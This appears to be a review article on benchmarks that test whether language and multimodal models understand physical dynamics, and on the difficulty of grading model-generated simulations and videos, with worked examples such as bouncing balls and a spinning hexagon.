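# Testing whether language models understand physical dynamics, and grading the simulations they generate

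## What is being tested, and why generated simulations are hard to grade

Physical dynamics is how a physical system changes over time under forces, contacts and conservation laws. For example, a ball falls and bounces, water settles to one level in two connected tubes, light bends as it enters glass, and a charged particle curves through a field. Researchers have built many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) to test whether language models, and multimodal models that also take in images or video, understand these dynamics. Some benchmarks use questions with one right answer, while others require the model to produce the motion itself, as a simulation program or a video. Simulations and videos are hard to grade because many different outputs can be correct and errors can be hard to see.

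### The spinning hexagon

In early 2025, an informal test of this kind spread among users of language models. A user asks a model for code that shows balls bouncing inside a spinning hexagon, then runs the code and looks at the result. To pass, the program has to apply gravity, detect when a ball touches a moving wall, and calculate the rebound. Artificial Analysis' *Balls bouncing inside a spinning hexagon* is a web version that shows animations side by side for visitors to compare by eye.

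Reading a simulation's code can reveal errors that are easy to miss when watching it run. *AZR Proposed Programs*, a web page, prints the complete programs that five models wrote in answer to one version of the prompt, around May 2025. The page is about one of those models, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which trains on tasks that it sets itself. The prompt calls for ten balls, gravity, friction and realistic bounces off the walls of a rotating hexagon. The program by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct stops with an error before it draws a single frame, because one function receives the hexagon's centre in the wrong format. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's program computes a rebound velocity but overwrites it with the old one a few lines later, so the balls drop straight through the walls. AZR's program reverses a ball's whole velocity at a wall, whereas a real bounce reverses only the part of the velocity that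 points into the wall. A ball skimming along a wall should therefore carry on in roughly the same direction, but in AZR's program it goes back the way it came.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote programs with the correct reflection rule for a stationary wall. But the walls rotate, and none of the five programs includes the push that a moving wall gives the ball. Four of the five also scatter the balls over most of the window instead of placing them inside the hexagon, as the prompt requires. In the 72B model's program, the hexagon covers a little under a quarter of that area, so on average only two or three of the ten balls start inside it. A viewer sees at once that balls are falling through walls or lying outside them, but hardly anyone would notice that the push is missing.

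### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

People who say that a model "understands physics" may mean any of four things, and the example of a ball dropped from 1 m onto a hard floor is enough to show the differences.

- **Stating a law** is writing that a falling object accelerates downward at *g*, about 9.81 m/s².
- **Choosing the law that applies** is seeing that conservation of mechanical energy gives the speed at the floor but not the height of the rebound, because the bounce itself loses energy. The rebound depends on the coefficient of restitution, the ball's speed just after the bounce divided by its speed just before.
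- **Predicting an outcome** is answering that with a restitution of 0.8 the ball comes back up to 0.64 m.
- **Producing a process that obeys the law** is writing a program, or generating a video, in which the ball has the right position and speed at every moment on the way.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. Models now do well on a wide range of physics tests, but *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that such results make it hard to separate reasoning from recall of established science. Its benchmark therefore has a model discover the laws of motion of a simulated world by interacting with it. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) reviews earlier tests in simulated environments and concludes that strong reasoning in language does not carry over into robust physical prediction and control.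 A model can also predict an outcome correctly without being able to simulate the motion that leads to it. Rebound height equals restitution squared times drop height, and because that formula does not include time, a model can get 0.64 m exactly right without representing how the ball moves in between.

### Engines, states, judges and scores

A physics engine, such as MuJoCo, Genesis, Chrono or PyBullet, is software that computes the motion of simulated objects step by step. For the falling ball, an engine with a time step of 0.01 s adds 0.098 m/s to the downward speed, moves the ball by the new speed times 0.01 s, checks whether it touches the floor, and repeats. A model can write a program that calls an engine, or write the arithmetic itself, as all five models did for the hexagon.

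A simulation's state consists of the positions, velocities and contacts at one moment. Halfway through a 1 m drop from rest, for example, a ball's state is a height of 0.5 m, a downward velocity of 3.13 m/s and no contact. Memery and Subr call the full sequence of states, one for each time step, a simulation trace.

A judge is a model that grades another model's output. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its benchmark, SimuScene. A language model is given a description of a physical scene and writes Python code, which the researchers run to produce a video. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video along with text and outputs text, then judges the video by answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For a charged particle climbing the inside of a dome, one question is whether its speed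 visibly decreases on the way up. The video counts as correct only if every answer is yes.

Because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, Wang and colleagues let each model try every scene eight times and report two figures. Avg@8 is the average success rate over the eight attempts. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that at least one of the eight solved. If a model gets four of its eight attempts right on one task and none right on another, its Avg@8 is 25% and its Pass@8 is 50%. The choice between them can change a ranking. On SimuScene, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had the best Avg@8, 21.5% against 20.5% for GPT-5, while GPT-5 had the better Pass@8, 59.9% against 52.7%. (All ten models in that comparison date from 2025, so the scores are no guide to what the newest models can do.)

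DeepSeek-R1-0528's failures cluster in certain scenes. If all scenes were equally hard and attempts were independent, a success rate of 21.5% per attempt would produce at least one success in eight attempts on about 86% of scenes. The model achieved this on only 52.7%, so it failed all eight attempts on nearly half the scenes, compared with the 14% expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

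κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two graders watch 100 videos, each passes 20, and they give the same verdict on 88. If each had picked 20 at random, they would both pass about 4 videos and both fail about 64, so they would agree on about 68 by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A grader who failed every video would still agree with either of them on 80 of the 100, but with a kappa of zero. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other, as in simulation benchmarks, where most outputs fail. The 87.8% agreement that Wang and colleagues report between their judge and human graders is a raw figure.

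### Three bouncing balls

The same small example illustrates every way of grading. It has three programs written for the prompt "a ball is dropped from 1 m and bounces", and it leaves out air resistance.

| Output | Motion while falling | Time to reach the floor | Speed at the floor | Rebound height | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accelerates at *g* | 0.45 s | 4.43 m/s | 0.64 m | yes |
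| B | constant 2.2 m/s | 0.45 s | 2.2 m/s | 0.64 m | no |
| C | accelerates at *g* | 0.45 s | 4.43 m/s | 0.81 m | yes |

The ball in output A has a coefficient of restitution of 0.8, so it rebounds to 0.8² × 1 m = 0.64 m. Output C obeys the same laws with a bouncier ball, whose coefficient is 0.9. Output B breaks Newton's second law, because a ball cannot keep a constant speed when gravity acts on it and nothing holds it up. Its bounce is also wrong. A ball must leave the floor at 3.54 m/s to rise 0.64 m under ordinary gravity, so the ball in B leaves the floor faster than it arrived, with about two and a half times the energy.

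B nevertheless looks roughly right. Its speed is the average speed of a real fall from 1 m, so it lands within a few thousandths of a second of A, and in a video at 24 frames per second the two balls reach the floor in the same frame interval. They are never more than about 25 cm apart. Real video generators make similar errors. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) had several generators continue a picture of a ball about to drop, timed the fall, and calculated the gravity it implied. Model averages ran from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², mostly well below gravity on Mars.

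### Why grading is hard

The prompt doesn't specify what the ball or the floor is made of, so it doesn't determine the restitution, and a grader who expects 0.64 m will wrongly reject C. Some benchmark prompts include such values. A bouncing-ball prompt in *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for simulation engines and video models, specifies a mass of 121 g for the ball, a coefficient of friction of 0.81 and a restitution of 0.58. But the ball hangs "high above" a plank, with no height given, so only the ratio of rebound height to drop height has a definite value, 0.58² or about 0.34.

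The hexagon prompt leaves more open, including the strength of gravity. AZR's program sets gravity to 0.1 pixels per frame per frame and the 72B Qwen model's program sets it to 0.5, for hexagons of the same size on the screen. Neither value is wrong, because each matches Earth's gravity at a different scale. At 60 frames per second, the weaker value is correct for a hexagon about 11 m across with balls half a metre wide, and the stronger value is correct for a hexagon about 2 m across with balls 11 cm wide. The prompt also doesn't say whether the balls should collide with one another, and in all five programs they pass through each other.

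Adding detail to a scene description can also make grading harder. In one scene that Wang and colleagues present as representative, a ball leaves a 1.2 m high ramp horizontally at no more than 3 m/s and lands 1.6 s later, all inside an enclosure 2 m long. A fall from 1.2 m takes half a second. To stay in the air for 1.6 s, the ball would need gravity below a tenth of Earth's, and at 3 m/s it would travel 4.8 m in that time. A program can't follow both the description and real physics, so the grader has to decide which to reward.

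Even a sound prompt allows many different valid programs, so the most obvious grading method, comparing the output with a known correct result (a reference), is unreliable. With A as the reference, B is off by up to 25 cm during the first half second and then follows A almost perfectly. C matches A exactly until the first bounce and then drifts away. When A lands for the second time, C is still 32 cm up, and A comes to rest after about 4 s while C keeps bouncing for more than 8. B is therefore closer to A on average over the whole clip, even though B is wrong and C is right. *Bounce and Learn* (2019), which trained a model to predict how real balls rebound, includes a similar case, in which a predicted path looks physically plausible but differs from the observed one because the prediction leaves out the ball's spin.

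Collisions make such gaps grow quickly. Suppose a ball with a radius of 10 pixels is heading straight for the centre of a fixed ball of the same size. Shifting its path sideways by one pixel tilts the line between the two centres at contact by about 3 degrees and turns the rebound direction by about 6 degrees. After another 200 pixels, the ball is 20 pixels from where it would have been. A second collision multiplies the error again, making it as large as the hexagon. Two correct programs with tiny differences in rounding or time step will therefore soon show ten balls in entirely different places. A grader can still check whether each bounce obeys the rules, but checking a given ball's position after ten seconds is pointless.

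The speed and acceleration that distinguish A from B are also invisible in a single frame. A frame of A at a height of 0.5 m looks identical to a frame of B at the same height, although the first ball is moving at 3.13 m/s and the second at 2.2 m/s. The difference shows only across several frames, as spacing that widens in A and stays even in B. Video also lacks a length scale and a reliable clock, so Thozhiyoor and colleagues note that a slow fall could in principle come from a wrong assumption about scale or frame rate. They corrected each generator's clock by a constant factor, which brought several average accelerations closer to 9.81 m/s², but the values still varied very widely from clip to clip.

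Ratios avoid part of this problem. An object falling from rest covers four times the distance in twice the time, whatever the units. Output B fails this test at any scale because its ball covers only twice the distance. But *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratios can also mislead. If the ball drifts away from a fixed camera as it falls, so that its distance from the lens grows from 1.10 to 1.20 units between the two measurements, a true ratio of 4 appears on the screen as 3.67. A grader who doesn't account for perspective would mistake this for a physics error.

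Generated code can run without error and still simulate the physics incorrectly. Programs by DeepSeek-R1-0528 ran without error in 99.7% of attempts on SimuScene and gave a playable video in 79.9%, but only 21.5% passed the judge's questions. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, lists three separate requirements: the code must run, it must implement the intended laws and parameters, and it must respect boundary conditions and the limits of numerical stability. A program can fail the last requirement even if every formula in it is right. At 60 frames per second, a ball moving at 4.43 m/s covers about 7 cm per frame, so it can pass through a thin floor if the program checks for contact only once per frame.

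### Two families of test

Tests with a fixed answer avoid nearly all of these difficulties. In the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which Epoch AI describes, a model sees a picture of a ball, some lines that will deflect it and three buckets, and has to name the bucket the ball will land in. Three human volunteers got every question right. Scoring means comparing two numbers, and nobody can dispute the result. But the answer carries little information, because a model that guesses will be right a third of the time, and one that imagines the wrong path may still pick the right bucket. If the models that wrote A and B were asked only how high a ball with restitution 0.8 rebounds from a drop of 1 m, both could answer 0.64 m and get full marks.

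Tests that ask a model to generate an output show the motion itself, including the error in B, but they need a grader that can find that error without rejecting C. Researchers have tried grading outputs by comparing them with a reference, giving them an overall score, choosing the better of two, answering a checklist, or running assertions, which are conditions a program checks on the simulation's state.

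## Written questions and physics problems

In the simplest tests with a fixed answer, a model reads a text-only question and either picks an option or writes a result. Early test sets covered common knowledge about household objects, and later ones covered problems that physics students solve.

### Everyday physical common sense

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) presents roughly 21,000 practical tasks, each with one right and one wrong solution. One task is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong one is to press and keep pushing. The task writers also wrote the wrong solutions, which had to sound reasonable. In about 60% of tasks, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. People chose correctly 95% of the time. The best model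 tested, RoBERTa, chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?*, built NEWTON, a larger set of 160,000 questions about eight properties of everyday objects, such as stiffness and brittleness. Some questions describe a situation and ask the model to choose one of four objects, for example the one to pack at the bottom of a backpack. GPT-4 got 96% of the backpack questions right and 88% across all nine situations. Other questions ask the model to rate one object on a three-point scale. GPT-4's agreement with human raters on these was only 50%, compared with 84% among the raters themselves. On stiffness, which the backpack questions depend on, its agreement was 8%. Choosing an object is much easier than rating one, because one of the four has the required property and the other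 three have its opposite, so a rough idea of stiffness is enough.

Both sets are now mainly of historical interest. RoBERTa had 355 million parameters, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Bisk and colleagues already thought that models trained on large amounts of web text might overtake people on their questions. The published scores are very weak evidence of a current model's physical knowledge.

### Problems that need a derivation

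Three sets from 2025 contain problems that take several steps to solve. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 500 problems that are hard to find online, written or adapted by physics students at Peking University. *UGPhysics* (2025) draws on undergraduate exercise books. *PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) draws on entrance exams and competitions, and its solutions average 8.1 steps overall and 15.6 in the hardest group.

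| Set | Problems | Level | How answers are checked | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 500 | high school to Physics Olympiad | software tests whether two formulas are equal | Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.9%, physics students 61.9% |
| UGPhysics | 5,520, in English and Chinese | undergraduate | fixed rules, then GPT-4o for answers the rules reject | o1-mini 49.8%, a DeepSeek model 56.3% |
| PhysReason | 1,200 | university entrance and competition | step by step, or a judge on the final answer | a DeepSeek model 34.1%, a GPT model 29.6% |

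The DeepSeek and GPT scores come from a survey, *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), which gives only the model family. Every score in the table dates from 2025. Leading models now do well on physics tests, so current scores are probably considerably higher.

Even a single right answer can be awkward to check, because it can be written in different units, such as 0.055 s or 55 ms. UGPhysics' rules put both numbers in scientific notation and compare only the number before the power of ten, with a tolerance of 1%. They therefore also accept 0.55 s, which is ten times too long, and GPT-4o doesn't catch the error because it reviews only the answers that the rules reject. Such cases seem to be rare, since the procedure agreed with human markers on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

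Other researchers leave all the grading to a judge model. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, give the usual reasons, which are that fixed rules mishandle scientific notation, unit prefixes, rounding and answers wrapped in explanation. PhysReason originally came with a step-by-step evaluation, which traced failures to four bottlenecks: applying theorems, understanding the physical process, calculating, and analysing the given conditions. More recently, *TIRE* (2026) used only PhysReason's 541 text-only questions with a single final answer and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash mark the answers, which is cheaper but doesn't show where a solution went wrong.

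The stored answer to a problem may be wrong. Qiu and colleagues examined 36 physics problems from OlympiadBench, an older competition set, and found that 14 had ambiguous wording or badly extracted answers. In one, the stored answer was a formula with its exponents still unknown, so the grader marked correct answers wrong.

### Partial credit for a formula

Each PHYBench answer is one formula, such as 2*mg* + 4*mv*₀²/*l* for the tension in a string. To compute the accuracy figures in the table, software simplifies the model's formula and the correct one and checks whether they are equal. Qiu and colleagues also defined the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score to give some credit for a nearly correct formula without relying on a judge.

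The software turns each formula into a tree whose nodes are its numbers, variables and operations. It then counts the fewest nodes that it has to insert, delete or change to turn the correct tree into the model's tree. Dividing that count by the number of nodes in the correct tree gives the relative distance *r*, and the score is

- 100 if *r* = 0,
- 60 − 100*r* if *r* is between 0 and 0.6,
- 0 if *r* is larger.

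For example, the correct rebound height for a ball dropped from height *H* with coefficient of restitution *k* is *k*²*H*. The expression tree for this formula has five nodes: a multiplication, *H*, a power, *k* and 2.

| Model's answer | Edits | *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* × *k* × *H* | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| *k*³*H* | 1 | 0.2 | 40 |
| *kH* | 2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| *H* | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *k*² + *H* | 1 | 0.2 | 40 |

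The first answer gets full marks because it simplifies to *k*²*H*. A model gets *H* by assuming that the bounce conserves energy, and a score of zero seems fair for choosing the wrong law. The score in the last row is less reasonable. The formula *k*² + *H* makes no physical sense because it adds a pure number to a length, yet it scores twice as much as *kH*, which is only missing a square. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all nodes alike and ignores physical dimensions.

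In a longer formula, a whole term often represents one physical effect, such as the contribution of an electric dipole to a potential. Leaving out a term of ten nodes therefore counts as 8 edits instead of 10.

The main benefit of partial credit is that it makes models easier to tell apart on hard tests, where right-or-wrong marking gives most of them many zeros. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems with EED scores separate models about as well as 1,500 problems marked right or wrong. Partial credit hardly changes the ranking of models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored below the students (49.5 against 70.4). However, a formula the software can't read scores zero, even if the physics behind it is good.

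### Recall or reasoning

The main objection to all these question sets is that a model may have recalled the right answer instead of working it out. The formula for a rebound appears in many textbooks, as do worked solutions to most standard problems.

One response is to check for leaked test items. *UGPhysics* does this by giving a model part of a problem and its solution and having it continue the text. An item counts as leaked if the model reproduces the next five words or word pieces exactly. Among eight models, the highest share of leaked items was 0.75%. But the check only detects memorised wording, so it would miss a model that had learned the standard method for a type of problem from many other examples. The models also did well on questions that call for knowledge and struggled with mathematical derivation, which is consistent with the objection.

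Qiu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving models a partly finished solution with a deliberate error in it and having them complete it. DeepSeek-R1 solved the original problem 97% of the time, but its success rate fell to 39% when the supplied working contained a wrong sign and 37% when the working left out the height *h*. Gemini 2.5 Pro also started at 97%, and fell to 95% with the wrong sign and 78% with the missing height. Qiu and colleagues take it as a sign of pattern matching when a model blindly continues a flawed solution. It could also be misplaced trust, since a student given half a solution by a teacher may not check it either.

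Their analysis of ordinary mistakes is more informative about physics. They located the first error in solutions by seven models to 50 problems. For most models, at least 90% of first errors came after the model had understood the situation correctly, and around nine in ten of those came from introducing an equation that didn't hold. Algebra slips were much rarer. The models knew the laws but misjudged whether they applied. A typical error was assuming that angular momentum is conserved while a magnetic field exerts a torque.

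### Physics problems in invented worlds

If the laws themselves are new, a model can't simply recall the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, published in June 2026, describes three worlds that don't follow modern physics:

- In the first, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv*). A steady push gives a steady speed, and a ball thrown off a cliff drops straight down as soon as it leaves the hand.
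- The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a cart stops because nobody is pushing it.
- In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, whether it is the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a cup of water or the radius of an orbit.

The models never see these rules. They get 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and work through four stages:

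1. **Induction:** find a small set of rules that explains all the observations.
2. **Formulation:** rewrite the rules so that somebody else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. **Prediction:** use the rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. **Review:** look back over the first three stages and say whether any of them contains an error.

Each stage runs in a new session, and only the final text of earlier stages carries over. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five trials per model in each world. To pass, a trial had to succeed at each of the first three stages, and in the first two worlds the set of rules also had to be well organised. The review stage counted separately.

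| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These totals make the models look worse at physics than they were. In the *F* = *mv* world, GPT-5.5 passed all three stages in every trial but failed three trials overall, only because its rules were redundant or poorly organised. If redundancy and organisation hadn't counted, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. Zhang also banned words such as "inertia" and "energy" from the first stage, and a model failed for using one even to say that it didn't apply.

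The zero for Decay World also needs careful interpretation, because a trial passed only if all its predictions were right. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were correct, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. If each prediction independently had a 62% chance of being right, only about one trial in seven would have all four numbers right.

Zhang found that wrong sizes usually came from applying ordinary physics. For example, a pendulum in Decay World starts at 10° and swings for 30 seconds. Its angle shrinks by 1% per second, which leaves 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.4°. A model may apply the 1% loss to the energy instead. Energy grows with the square of the angle, so the angle then shrinks by only about 0.5% per second and ends at 8.6°.

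So the models did more than recall answers, but their knowledge of real physics kept interfering. None of the 45 numerical predictions in the *F* = *mv* world reverted to the value that Newton's law gives, which would be hard to explain if the models only retrieved familiar results. However, Gemini reverted to Newton's law at the induction stage in four of its five trials in that world. With five trials per model in each world, the differences between models could easily be due to chance, and Zhang presents them as descriptive only.

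The models were poor at detecting their own errors. Among trials that failed at an earlier stage, the review wrongly reported no error in 5 of 6 cases for *F* = *mv*, 7 of 9 for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World.

Grading was also difficult, even though everything was text. A Claude model and a GPT model each graded every answer, and a human settled their disagreements. In the first audited round for Aristotle's world, the human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputed cases. For *F* = *mv*, the human sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12, so choosing a judge based on results from one world would have meant using the worse judge for the other.

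Wiemann and colleagues also test models on simulated worlds with altered laws, but give them numerical trajectories instead of descriptions. The strongest of eleven models passed only half of the 22 worlds, and models consistently failed when something hidden, such as an invisible mass, affected the motion. Each model also had to submit its proposed law as Python code, which requires more than a written answer.

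### What a written answer leaves out

Written problems test knowledge of physical laws and algebra, and PHYBench suggests that models most often went wrong in choosing which law applies. But these problems never require a model to produce or recognise motion. On PhySimCode, a benchmark for generated simulations, models that state physical laws well still fail to infer them from video.

A model can get every written numerical prediction about Decay World right without encountering a problem that arises in simulating it. Each prediction only requires multiplying the starting value by 0.99 for every second that passes. A program that takes 1% off every object's speed each second, and leaves the rest of mechanics alone, correctly slows a ball on a smooth track by 1% per second. But a weight on a spring loses only about 0.5% of its amplitude per second, because on average half of its energy is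 stored in the spring, where a loss of speed doesn't affect it. After 100 seconds, an amplitude of 10 cm has fallen to 6.1 cm, whereas in one of Zhang's observations it is 3.7 cm. To reach 3.7 cm, the programmer has to take 2% per second off the weight's speed or change how the spring works.

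## Predicting and controlling motion in images, video and simulators

Other tests with a fixed answer show the model a scene instead of describing it in words. The model has to judge whether a clip is physically possible, predict what happens next, or act on the scene to produce a given result. A simulator or a recording supplies the right answer, so grading is about as easy as for written questions.

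### Judging whether a clip is possible

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists show them possible and impossible events and measure surprise from their behaviour or bodily responses. Several benchmarks apply this method, called violation of expectation, to models. The clips in each matched set have the same objects and setting, but the impossible versions break a physical principle.

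In IntPhys, an early benchmark of this kind, the model gives each clip a plausibility score. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the IntPhys task on object permanence, the principle that objects continue to exist when out of sight. An object may disappear behind a screen, but a clip is impossible if the objects that appear when the screen moves don't match the ones that were there before.

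*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024) adapted 16 such tests for models that answer in words. Each test has 128 possible and 128 impossible clips, all ten seconds long and made with a game engine. In one test, a ball rolls towards a barrier while a screen hides part of the scene. The barrier stops the ball in the possible version, but in the impossible version the ball ends up on the far side, so it must have gone through the barrier or jumped to a new place. The model must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ball's final position is plausible given how objects behave on Earth.

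The screen hides the violation, so the model can't find it in a single frame and has to consider the whole clip. Matching the clips also makes guessing useless, since a model that always answers yes is right exactly half the time.

People judged about 80% of the clips correctly by majority vote among three viewers, so a single viewer was probably less accurate. In one test, viewers failed to notice that a ball rebounded at the wrong angle. All seven versions of the video models scored 50% or less, but this is weak evidence about their grasp of physics, because they scored only 11% to 27%, about what guessing would give, when asked which of four directions a ball was rolling. GPT-4, which read descriptions of the events instead of watching them, judged 75% correctly. The video models had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, and their scores are now out of date.

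IntPhys 2, released in 2025, uses more complex synthetic scenes. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* tracks how frontier models compare with people on it. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that such yes-or-no verdicts mainly test shallow intuition. A correct verdict doesn't show what the model noticed, if anything. Some PhysVista tasks require the model to give the seconds during which a violation occurs or identify every principle the video breaks. These abilities also matter for grading, because many researchers use vision-language models to judge generated videos.

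### Predicting what happens next

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test, in which a ball falls past ramps into one of three buckets, has 100 problems. The prompt guides the model through the task, with reminders to consider gravity, the angle of each line and the ball's slight bounce. Some of the scores Epoch AI lists are averages of two or three runs, and others come from a single run. Small differences in score mean little with so few problems, because a model with a true success rate of 80% could easily score 76% on one set of 100 and 84% on another.

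*BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction on a simulated billiard table. The model is shown seven numbered balls, an arrow for the cue ball's direction and a number for its speed. It is also given the friction coefficient and told that collisions lose no energy. For a time between one and five seconds ahead, it must predict which balls and walls the cue ball will have hit and where every ball will be. A predicted position counts as correct if it is within one ball radius of the true one.

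Suppose the cue ball starts 0.5 units from the left end of a table 2 units long and moves straight right at 0.6 units per second. In five seconds it would travel 3 units without friction and about 2.75 with friction. With friction, it reaches the right wall after 1.5 units and travels the remaining 1.25 back, so it ends up about 0.75 units from the left end (ignoring the width of the ball). The calculation is easy until the cue ball hits another ball, after which small errors grow as they do in the spinning hexagon.

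GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 73.6%, with 74% on balls hit and 90% on walls hit. It is no longer current, so newer models may do better, especially on walls. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 got only 16% and 20% on balls hit, yet did well on final positions. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to a "stasis bias", a tendency to predict that nothing will collide when the outcome is hard to work out.

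The collision scores don't fit that explanation well. About half the scenes contain no collision between balls, so a model that always predicted none would get about half the scenes entirely right. It would score far above the actual 16%, unless the scoring gives little credit for correctly predicting that a ball will not be hit.

However, the good scores on final positions could be due to balls that stay still. Only the cue ball is moving at the start. If each ball counts separately, as the scoring rule suggests, a model that copied the starting positions would get six of the seven balls right (86%) in a scene without collisions, and five (71%) if the cue ball hit one other ball and nothing else moved. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78% for positions after one second, which is between those two figures. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate motion.

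Longer reasoning raised the score on balls hit from 16% with GPT-5.4 to 78% with GPT-5.4-Pro, which used roughly eight times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 probably contained information about how balls collide but made too little use of it.

### Small changes that reverse the outcome

A model can often predict correctly by describing what usually happens in scenes like the one shown. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) makes this harder with 427 pairs of nearly identical pictures. Each picture shows a chain reaction built from parts such as ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. The pictures in a pair differ slightly in one quantity, and that difference determines whether one person in the scene lives or dies.

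In one pair, person A pushes a stone ball that sets off two rows of dominoes. At the end of the chain, a small ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw, whose spikes hang over person C. If the stone counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes come down on C. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip. The question is "Who dies if A pushes the ball?", and the model has to give the fate of every person.

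Ferrara put each question to models with four levels of help: no hint, a general reminder to consider quantities in the picture, a hint pointing to the deciding step, and the calculation with the numbers it needed. For the seesaw, the deciding step was working out whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight. The model had to compare the turning effect of the ball (its weight times its horizontal distance from the pivot) with the turning effect that holds the empty seesaw in place. Claude Opus 5.5 got both versions of the seesaw question wrong without help and both right with the calculation.

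The table gives results on the full set. The deciding person is the one whose fate differs between the two pictures. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets everyone's fate right in both pictures.

| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, with calculation | Whole pair, no hint | Whole pair, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
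| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 51% | 76% | 1% | 15% |

A model that gives the same answer for both pictures scores 50% on the deciding person. On a subset of 124 pictures, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69% without hints and Gemini 4 Argon 71%, so the test is far from solved.

Misreading the pictures explains little of this. Three Claude models scored 57% to 59% from pictures and 60% to 64% when they got the exact coordinates as text. Pointing out the deciding step raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 59% to 65%. The Claude models that answered the full set gave the same answer to both pictures in at least half of the pairs, which suggests that they described a likely chain reaction without calculating whether it would happen. They were also overconfident, as they were right only about 60% of the time when they put the deciding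 person's chance of dying at 80% or more, or at 20% or less.

Ferrara concludes that models fail at the quantitative step. The evidence supports this, but the final hint gives models both a method and quantities that a still picture can't show, such as the speed of an arriving ball as measured in the simulator. The improvement therefore reflects both knowing what to calculate and not having to estimate the inputs, and Ferrara didn't measure how well models estimate them.

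The pairs are also deliberately close to a tipping point. A person who roughly pictures the chain reaction might overlook a quarter of a grid square too, though there are no human scores for comparison. The Claude models were right 85% to 90% of the time without any hint when a person's fate was the same in both pictures. They seem to have an idea of how the scene will unfold, but it is too rough for close cases.

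### Working backwards and measuring

Lin and colleagues' CaveBench, also from November 2026, reverses the task. The model is shown what happened inside a device and must infer what somebody did to it from outside. The 20 simulated devices cover mechanics, heat, electromagnetism, sound and light.

One device contains two metal leaves, which move closer together when an insulating slab slides in. The model gets a description of the device, a list of possible operations and a picture of the starting state. It then gets one picture for each operation and has to name the operations in order. A model can know the general rule and still get an operation wrong. In one example, the small model Qwen3.5-9B correctly recalled that inserting the slab brings the leaves together, but it answered that the slab was fully in when the remaining gap showed that it was only halfway in.

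The device doesn't reset between operations, so a picture can still show the effects of earlier ones. An answer counts as correct only if it gets every operation right. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of 27 models, with 84% on questions about one operation and 68% on questions about six. GPT-6.1 Terra got 65% on six operations, but the next best, GPT-6 Luna, got 28.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 21.5% and 16.5%. The comparison leaves out larger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's models would outperform them too.

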